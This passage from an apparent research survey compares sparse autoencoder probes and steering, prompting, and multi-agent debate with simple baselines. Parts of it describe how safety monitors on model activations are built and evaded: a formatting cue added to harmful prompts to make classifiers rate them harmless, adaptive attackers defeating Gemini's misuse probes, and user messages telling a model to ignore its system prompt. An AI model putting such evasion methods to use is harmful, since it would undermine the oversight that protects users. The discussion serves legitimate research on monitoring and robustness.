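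Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ measures the concept, and $q$ determines which tokens count most. When SAE probes and baselines both used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes could use max-pooling but the baselines still used only the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6%. Adding attention probes to the baselines and letting both sides choose between pooling and the last token reduced this to 8.7%, so most of the apparent benefit of SAEs came from using the whole prompt.

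*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, gives SAEs somewhat better support. Tillman and Mossing tested probes on GPT-4o's activations for harassment, violence, incorrect factual answers and film-review sentiment. Max-pooled probes on an SAE with about half a million latents did better than probes on raw activations. But the raw-activation probes read either the last token or a maximum over tokens, so the result is open to the same objection. The SAE probes also worked best with about 1,000 latents, which doesn't support the idea that a handful of concepts is enough.

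Tillman and Mossing recommended SAE probes only when little compute is available at inference. Otherwise they preferred a much simpler method, which adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trains a linear probe on the activations that follow. This method needed fewer labelled examples and generalised well.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

The question-mark latent was useful to Smith and colleagues even though their SAE probes lost. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are suited to discovery tasks like this one, where the researcher doesn't know the concept in advance. For example, an auditor might want to learn what is biasing a model's decisions, or a doctor might want to learn what predicts an illness. The negative results come from tasks like probing and steering, where the researcher starts with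 a concept and wants to detect it or act on it.

Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples in widely used datasets. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including some that CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, labels as grammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label for 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

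The other example was a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about style.

However, logistic regression, a simple baseline, could also find both faults. Most of the sentences that it marked as ungrammatical but the dataset labeled grammatical were in fact ungrammatical. For the ChatGPT dataset, the researchers ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation marks. The lead authors had thought that only an SAE could find such cues, until a colleague suggested this check.

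SAEs still have a practical advantage here. A linear probe combines all its cues into one score, so the strongest can hide the others, while an SAE lists them separately. The lead authors expect their baseline to fail when the misleading cue is only the second or third most important. They also found SAEs considerably easier to use, because public tools already provide labels for the latents.

Bricken and colleagues showed that a cue found in this way can matter for security. A latent for a particular formatting style strongly influenced their classifier because that style was more common in the harmless training prompts. When they added text in this style to 300 harmful prompts, in three variants each, both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier rated almost all of them as harmless. Attacks based on cues from the raw activations were much less effective. But Bricken and colleagues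 found those cues by inspecting individual numbers in the activation, and running the whole probe over ordinary text might have turned up better ones.

### Do SAEs recover features that really exist?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them at a time, with random strengths. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, so that a perfect solution was possible.

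When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. BatchTopK, a popular design, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while plain TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other designs only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

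Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, also traced the problem to the SAE's dictionary, using their own artificial data. They replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation. The algorithm did not close the gap when it used the SAE's dictionary, whose directions were substantially wrong. With the true dictionary, it recovered the features almost perfectly, even in combinations that had never occurred in training.

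They use these results to defend superposition, and warn that linear probes also have limits. Suppose a model has a million concepts, of which 100 are present at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 dimensions, according to the theory of sparse signals, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000. In their artificial data, a linear probe that was perfect on the training combinations could fail on new ones.

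This is a good explanation of how SAEs could lose even if the argument behind them is sound. It applies less well to Smith and colleagues' experiment, in which a linear probe did generalise to new jailbreaks. A probe for one concept doesn't have to recover all million, so the limit on recovering all of them is weak evidence of whether that probe will work. On real activations, sparse search with a better-trained dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets tested with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, this method was the only unsupervised one to beat probes on raw activations.

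### Dictionaries with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues instead compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values, using standard measures of quality. If a high score on those measures means that an SAE has learned the model's concepts, the partly random SAEs should score much lower.

A frozen decoder keeps a random dictionary and trains only the encoder. A frozen encoder fixes which pattern each latent responds to and trains the rest. A soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but only while they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

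| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing column gives accuracy on tasks such as identifying a text's language or topic, where guessing scores 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers swap latent values between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

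*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measured interpretability by having one language model describe a latent from the texts that activate it. A second model then used the description to predict whether the latent would respond to 100 other texts. The ICML version reports that the random baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

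"Match" slightly overstates the result. No single partly random SAE reached both scores. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which was far behind on editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen one. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It was better in all 30 on reconstruction. At a later layer of the Gemma model, the best baseline's probing accuracy was 6% below the trained SAE's with one design and 9.5% below with another.

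The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training can tilt each latent a long way towards something useful. A unit vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a feature, the probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. The extra freedom helped, but most of the performance didn't depend on it.

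The interpretability score also depends on the encoder, which determines which texts activate each latent. In both versions that restrict the decoder, training can still adjust the encoder freely. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The headline figures therefore don't show that random directions are as meaningful as trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues draw the more modest conclusion that these measures can't establish that an SAE has found a model's concepts. With more than 70,000 latents, some will correlate with almost any topic by chance, so one good latent for French or for sports news is weak evidence. The comparison also takes little enough compute to become routine. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a frozen random decoder as a baseline for SAEs trained on numerical summaries of satellite data. Training clearly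 helped on one dataset, where the trained SAEs left 8.4% of the variance unexplained and the baseline left almost half.

### Probes in deployed systems

Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the linear probe worked, and suggested using such probes to monitor frontier models cheaply. A monitor has to check every conversation, so its cost matters nearly as much as its accuracy. Running a second language model on every conversation can double the cost of a service, while a probe reuses activations the first model has already computed.

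Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, linear probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers when both refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

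Google DeepMind has put probes for cyberattack misuse into publicly available versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that the best probes did about as well as classifiers that prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two, with the probe classifying the clear cases and the language model classifying the uncertain ones (about 8% of prompts), produced fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide.

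The successful Gemini probes were more complicated than the one in Smith and colleagues' experiment. A plain linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a long prompt can dilute the score of a harmful passage. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 5 in a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.05 in one of 10,000. The Gemini researchers therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of tokens. Even these did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to evade the monitor.

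*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest monitor, a small recurrent network that departs further from the linear probe by carrying information from one token to the next. Reflection AI built it to monitor its Beam model. The network has about 350,000 weights and was trained on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in validation, it caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. Like the probes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it reads the model's activations directly, without an SAE.

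## Steering with sparse autoencoder features, compared with prompting

Researchers also hoped to use SAE latents for steering. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and the model began to mention the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. If every latent worked like this, a developer could look up a concept in the dictionary and turn it up or down. But a developer can also just tell the model in the prompt to mention the bridge, and this simple baseline did far better than SAE steering on the best-known steering benchmark.

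### How feature steering works

The usual procedure is clamping, which edits an activation $x$ in four steps:

1. Encode $x$ to get its latents $z$, then decode them to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$.
3. Set the chosen latent, $z_f$, to a fixed value $\alpha$, leave the other latents unchanged and decode again.
4. Add the error back, so that the model keeps the information that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

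The model then continues from the edited activation. The decoder is linear, so everything cancels except the change to the chosen latent. If $d_f$ is that latent's direction in the dictionary, the result is

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

The SAE from the previous section, with three directions in two dimensions, encoded the activation (0.5, 0.87) as latents of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These decode to (0.25, 0.435), which leaves an error of (0.25, 0.435). Clamping the first latent to 3 changes the decoded vector to (2.75, 0.435), and adding the error gives (3, 0.87). Adding 2.5 times the first direction, (1, 0), to the original activation gives the same result.

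Clamping therefore pushes the activation along one fixed direction, as difference-in-means steering does. The encoder affects only the length of the push, which is shorter when the latent is already active. A simpler version skips the encoder and always adds the same multiple of $d_f$.

### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, with fine-tuning and with several other ways of finding a direction, using Gemma-2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the automatically written labels of SAE latents, so the SAE had a candidate latent for every concept. There were 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training responses that included it and 72 that did not.

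To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept. They used five to choose the best steering strength and scored the responses to the other five. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt instructing the model to include the concept in its answer.

A language model judge rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and was fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, and is 0 if any rating is 0:

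$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later defence of SAE steering, includes some rated responses. With a latent for alcohol amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about drinking too much. The response was rated 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score, the harmonic mean, was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a latent for China amplified, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response was rated 2, 0 and 1, so it scored 0, although the ordinary average is 1. The harmonic mean heavily penalises a common failure of steering, in which amplification strong enough to add the concept also ruins the answer.

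Prompting was the best steering method overall, followed by fine-tuning. On the 9-billion-parameter model, prompting averaged 1.07 over the two layers' concepts, the best fine-tuning method (LoReFT) averaged 0.77, and SAEs averaged 0.17. On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT tied at 0.71, and SAEs scored 0.16. Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, and SAEs were again uncompetitive. But for steering, difference in means averaged only 0.24 on both models, so its lead over SAEs was much smaller than prompting's.

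*AxBench* also introduced ReFT-r1, a method that uses the training responses to learn one direction per concept for both detection and steering. It averaged 0.52 for steering on the larger model, three times the SAE score. ReFT-r1 also pushes activations along a single direction, so the SAEs' low score can't be due to a general limit on steering along one direction. The SAE directions were apparently the wrong ones for the concepts in their labels.

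Poor labels are one possible reason for the SAEs' weak results, as *AxBench* acknowledges. The paper therefore also tests a version that ignores the labels and uses the training data to choose the latent that best detects each concept. This made SAEs much better at detection but not at steering. On the larger model, the steering scores were 0.186 and 0.143 at the two layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for the original latents. Using the simpler steering procedure doesn't seem to have hurt the SAE results either, since *AxBench* reports lower scores for clamping.

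### Latents that detect and latents that produce

A latent that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that many of the latents AxBench tested respond to a concept without steering the model toward it. To identify latents that do steer the output, they first multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token predictions, and found the 20 tokens that the direction most promotes.

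The input score is the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers amplified the latent while the model read the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They then took the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens:

$$\text{output score} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

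When the token ranks near the top, the output score nearly equals the token's probability. One latent, which promoted words for hair, had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Amplifying it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Another latent, which activated on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

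Few latents scored highly on both measures. In the first half of the network's layers, most had high input scores but near-zero output scores. The pattern reversed in the last third. Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only latents with high output scores. The other scores in this table come from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
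|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, unfiltered, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Part of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report appeared before they filtered anything. Their unfiltered rerun scored well above the published figures, and they attribute the gap to a different sample of instructions or to instability in the judge. This gap accounts for a little under a third of the total gain at layer 20 and about three-quarters at layer 31. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, filtering improved steering by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. That is still a useful gain, especially for a test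 that needs one run of the model per latent and no labelled data.

The comparison with other methods is less reliable, because filtering removes concepts as well as latents. A latent that reliably promotes a few related words probably represents something concrete, such as hair, and concrete concepts may be easier to steer towards with any method. Arad and colleagues compared their filtered scores with the other methods' scores on all the concepts, and didn't rerun the other methods on only the concepts that remained. The filtered results also don't help a developer who needs to steer towards one of the discarded concepts.

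### Does a readable latent steer better?

The usual argument for steering with SAEs rather than other directions is that people can interpret the latents. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better at steering. They trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three models, scored each for interpretability and measured how well it steered, as in AxBench. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

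They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by 53% on average compared with selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score, although some of the gain may come from keeping whichever group of latents steered best for each SAE. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero, which undercuts the main reason for using SAE directions.

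### New labels for the same latents

Jørgensen and Hansen still steered with one latent but replaced the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for a tag that this activity predicted well. They discarded rare tags and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. Then they clamped each latent at 20 strengths and judged the results as in AxBench.

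With labels from several of the forums, steering scores were close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Prompting still scored higher. The results held up reasonably well on four forums and one layer that the researchers had not used while developing the method, but the same approach did not steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model well.

As in Arad and colleagues' comparison, the reference score came from the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA with the new labels. Those labels noticeably improved prompting, possibly because models understand simple tags more easily than automatically written descriptions. LoRA might have improved too, in which case SAEs would still be behind it.

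When only the concept was rated, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed, so the rest of the difference must come from fluency and instruction following. The latents added the right concept but made the answers worse. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this, describing feature steering as "controlled damage" and saying that this makes it less useful in deployed products.

Some of the zero scores may be judging errors. When the researchers amplified a latent matched to ornithology, the model wrote a history of Walt Disney that began with his early life as a "mousey-looking bird", and the judge gave it a concept score of 0. A trial with students found no clear evidence that the judge's scores favoured one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule this out.

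### Labels, tuning or the SAE?

Jørgensen and Hansen attribute part of the original gap to tuning. They describe AxBench as using one steering strength for every latent, and expected to do better by choosing it separately for each, but AxBench already chose it separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use 15 instructions to choose the strength instead of 5, which should make the choice more reliable. The extra instructions probably explain little of their improvement, because when they tested 100 random latents with the original labels, the scores were similar to AxBench's.

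The choice of latents had a clearer effect. The latents that the method selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their original labels. This improvement didn't require training a new type of SAE, so AxBench's low scores were at least partly due to the latents it tested and their labels.

It is harder to explain why choosing latents with labelled data helped here but not in AxBench. Going by Arad and colleagues, the texts that activate a latent should be a poor guide to its effects. Yet when Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the output score and chose latents by activations alone, performance fell only modestly. The difference is probably that AxBench had to find a latent for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could search 131,000 latents for the 50 clearest matches with any of a forum's tags. If so, their result shows that some SAE latents steer well,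 but not that a good one exists for whatever concept a developer needs.

### Does supervised selection defeat the purpose?

SAEs were supposed to make labelled examples of each concept unnecessary. Arad and colleagues' output score fits this aim because it compares a latent's effect with the tokens its own direction promotes. Jørgensen and Hansen's method needs labels, but one collection of tagged posts can be used to name many latents at once, and users had already tagged the posts for other reasons.

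The advantage of using an SAE is smaller when a researcher must collect examples for one particular behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studies such methods, which compare latents on desired and undesired outputs and combine the latents that differ most. A researcher with these examples could instead subtract one set's average activation from the other's, without using an SAE.

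SAE latents still improved steering on some tasks. In changing the sentiment of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's output, a plain difference in means succeeded 45% of the time. Selecting the SAE latents with the largest differences in average activation raised this to 60%, and adding latents with similar directions raised it to 63%, with some loss of fluency. But on a task about conflicting knowledge with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the plain difference in means scored 60.3%, and no SAE method did better.

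Liu and colleagues add neighbouring latents because SAEs often split one concept into several similar latents, some of which look unimportant on their own. This splitting may also explain why a single latent can be a poor choice for steering. However, methods that combine a hundred or more latents, as theirs usually do, use the SAE to clean up a difference in means, which is very different from finding the latent for one readable concept and amplifying it.

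### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that comparing steering with prompting may be unfair, because developers train chat models to follow written instructions. There is some evidence that prompting's lead depends on this training. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained directions on pairs of responses with and without a concept, so that adding a direction made the response with the concept more likely and removing it made the ordinary response more likely. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, LoRA trained the same way scored 0.80 and 0.79 on the two sets of concepts, compared with 0.70 and 0.73 for prompting. On models with 9 to 27 billion parameters, which presumably follow instructions better, prompting beat every trained method. At 27 billion, it scored 1.55, compared with 1.27 for the best trained direction.

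This doesn't make the baseline unfair for a developer choosing a method, because the model already follows instructions and a prompt is easier to write than an SAE is to train. The objection is stronger if the aim is to find out whether SAE latents match the model's own concepts, because how well a prompt works is not evidence about that. A better test would compare SAE directions with other directions for the same concept. SAEs also lost that comparison in AxBench, by a wide margin to ReFT-r1 and by a smaller one to difference in means.

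AxBench also favored prompting by testing only concepts that someone had already put into words. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included some targets that are harder to describe. Prompting did far better on the easily described targets, such as answering in lowercase or without commas. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it succeeded 89.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% for the best internal method and 19.2% for an SAE. No internal method ever made a model end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". This isn't surprising, since a constant push on the activations is poorly suited to producing a sentence that must appear once, at the end.

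On mathematical reasoning, however, steering beat prompting. The researchers built directions from the difference between a stronger model's correct solutions and the tested model's own attempts, a difference that would be hard to express as an instruction. On 280 problems, a linear probe's direction raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 81.4% to 84.3%, while prompting lowered it to 79.3%. Internal methods also did slightly better on some safety judgements. When judging whether an agent's next action was safe, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 48.9% with prompting and 51.1% with the top principal component of paired differences, the same kind of calculation that rivalled CCS.

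These exceptions don't help SAEs much. Cai and colleagues tested SAE steering only on the Gemma model, where it left safety judgements unchanged at 33.8% and slightly lowered accuracy on the 280 maths problems. It did beat prompting on 600 long conversations in which the model had to use software tools, but only by seven successes (1.17%) to six (1.00%).

### When steering is worth having anyway

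Researchers may want to steer with a latent to test its label, even when they have no practical use for the output. A label based on the texts that activate a latent may reflect a coincidence in those texts. If amplifying the latent makes the model write about the labelled concept, that is causal evidence for the label. A prompt can't provide this evidence because it doesn't isolate the latent. The damage to fluency from steering also matters less in an experiment than in a product.

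Steering can also be useful when a user tries to override the system prompt, which developers use to set rules for a model. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested ways to stop a model from producing a concept. Under ordinary conditions, an instruction in the system prompt worked better than subtracting a trained direction, scoring 1.26 against 1.03 on the 27-billion-parameter model. They then used 20 simpler rules and had the user tell the model to ignore the system prompt. The system prompt scored 0.28, or 0.14 when they put it after the user's message, while the trained direction scored 0.73.

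The system prompt was generally weaker against this attack on larger models, because models that follow instructions better also follow the attacker's instructions better. A user who can only type messages can't remove a direction that the developer subtracts from the activations. But steering's advantage depends on the attack. When Wu, Yu and colleagues instead filled the prompt with examples of the model breaking its rules, steering was much better than a system prompt placed before the user's message but only about as good as one placed after it. They used trained directions in all these tests, so the results support steering in general more than they support SAEs.

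## Debate between models, compared with majority vote

Researchers use the word "debate" for two methods with different aims. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own to reach a more accurate answer. The simple baseline is a majority vote without discussion. In judged debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a less capable or less informed judge. This method aims to help people or weaker models supervise stronger ones. Its usual baselines are a judge who answers alone and a judge who hears from a single advisor.

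### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five models answer a yes-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of the five are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

If five models answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. With 15 such models, the vote is right 78.7% of the time. But if each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time. Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer the models already tend to give.

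The gain from voting depends on how independent the models' errors are. If all five models give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, the vote is right 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 68.3% = 64.1% of the time. In this set-up, the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.95, the vote is right 60.4% of the time, hardly better than the 60% from asking one model.

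*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlated errors in juries made up of copies of one model, which graded other models' answers. The correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 juries and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax juries.

### Separating the vote from the discussion

Multi-agent debate usually ends with a vote, so a good final score doesn't show that the discussion helped. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from that of voting by also taking a vote on the answers the agents gave before any discussion. They used five agents and seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school maths, medicine and formal logic. They tried three debate formats, in which agents saw all the other answers, saw only some of them, or communicated through a central agent.

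| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best debate format, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Same format, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |

With Qwen, majority voting raised accuracy almost five points above a single model's. Two rounds of discussion then lowered it by about three points and tripled the number of model calls, from 5 to 15.

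Qwen's gap between vote and debate comes entirely from the arithmetic benchmark, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote was about two points ahead on those six. These results suggest that discussion, at least over two rounds, adds nothing rather than doing serious harm.

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared five published debate methods with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a single model reasons step by step before answering. They used nine benchmarks and four models. No debate method did significantly better than chain-of-thought prompting in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. A majority vote among several chain-of-thought answers usually did best.

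Multi-agent debate's reputation probably comes partly from comparisons with weaker baselines. Using GPT-4o-mini, Zhang and colleagues found that debate beat simply asking the model the question in 34 of 45 comparisons, which agrees with earlier work. They also found that three of the five debate methods corrected many wrong answers but overturned many right ones, while the two more cautious methods did less of both.

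### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief is a tally. If an agent has three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, it answers correctly with probability 3/5. In each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it sees, including its own.

Suppose five agents all start with a tally of 3–2 and each sees all five answers. On average, three of the answers are right, so the average new tally is 6–4, which is still a belief of 60%. If four are right, the tally becomes 7–3, and if only two are right, it becomes 5–5. Weighted by probability, the belief across all possible outcomes averages exactly 60%.

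The same holds for any numbers. Let $A$ be the total of an agent's counts, $p$ its belief in the right answer, $N$ the number of answers it sees and $C$ the number of those that are right. Its new belief is $(Ap + C)/(A + N)$. If the agents it listens to have an average belief equal to its own, the expected value of $C$ is $Np$, so

$$E[\text{new belief}] = \frac{Ap + Np}{A + N} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. On the real benchmarks, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, which is consistent with a martingale.

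The theorem concerns the average agent, and a final vote can do worse than the theorem suggests. In the example, a vote before discussion is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote after one round is right only 66.7%, because all five agents have updated on the same answers and now tend to be wrong together.

The theorem assumes that agents only count answers, and whether it applies to real debates depends mostly on that assumption. Supporters of debate expect a correct answer with a good argument to be more persuasive than a wrong answer with a bad one, but the model leaves arguments out. The theorem therefore shows that discussion needs some such advantage for the truth, but it doesn't rule that advantage out. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theorem with one by Hu and colleagues, who proved that debate can beat a vote under other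 assumptions.

Choi and colleagues also biased debate toward correct answers by preventing agents from abandoning one once they had given it. This raised Qwen's average accuracy to 82.9% after five rounds, but it requires knowing the correct answers. When they used the majority answer in place of the correct one, two-round debate improved from about 73% to 76%, just short of the 76.9% for voting alone.

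### Mixing models and sharing confidence

If copies of a model make the same mistakes, one remedy is to use different models. Zhang and colleagues changed four debate methods so that each response came from either GPT-4o-mini or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, chosen at random. Three of the four methods then did better on average than they did with either model alone. The simplest method scored 76.7%, compared with 74.3% using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% using only Llama.

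That comparison doesn't include a vote among the same mixture of models, so the gain may come from mixing models rather than from discussion. On the seven benchmarks where voting was possible, the mixed debate averaged 80.0%, while a plain vote among GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 80.4%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that mixing different models on a panel improves the discussion itself. The seven models on each panel read a debate, judged it separately and then discussed it. Discussion raised the average accuracy of judges on mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance.

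The difference lay in which judges changed their minds. On the panels of copies, judges who were outnumbered but right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges who were outnumbered and wrong switched to the right one 8.6% of the time. On mixed panels these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The researchers also gave the mixed panels different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. They tested voting only on panels of copies, which again leaves out the most useful baseline, voting on mixed panels.

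Mixing different models doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

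In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote missed many of these. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote could still be a sensible choice for someone without an answer key, who wouldn't know which model was best.

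Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried two ways of making debate favor the right answer. They generated ten answers and started the debate with the five that differed most, which made it more likely that at least one was right. They also trained the agents to state their confidence and to take each other's into account. If confident answers are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer rises during the debate, and the martingale result no longer applies.

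Across six benchmarks, the combined method beat a majority vote by an average of 1.7 points with a Qwen model and 2.4 points with a Llama model. The training used correct answers from four of the six benchmarks, but the method also beat the vote on the other two. The majority vote used models without this training and did not weight their answers by confidence. Comparing the method with a confidence-weighted vote among the trained models would show how much of the gain requires discussion.

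### The argument for judged debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

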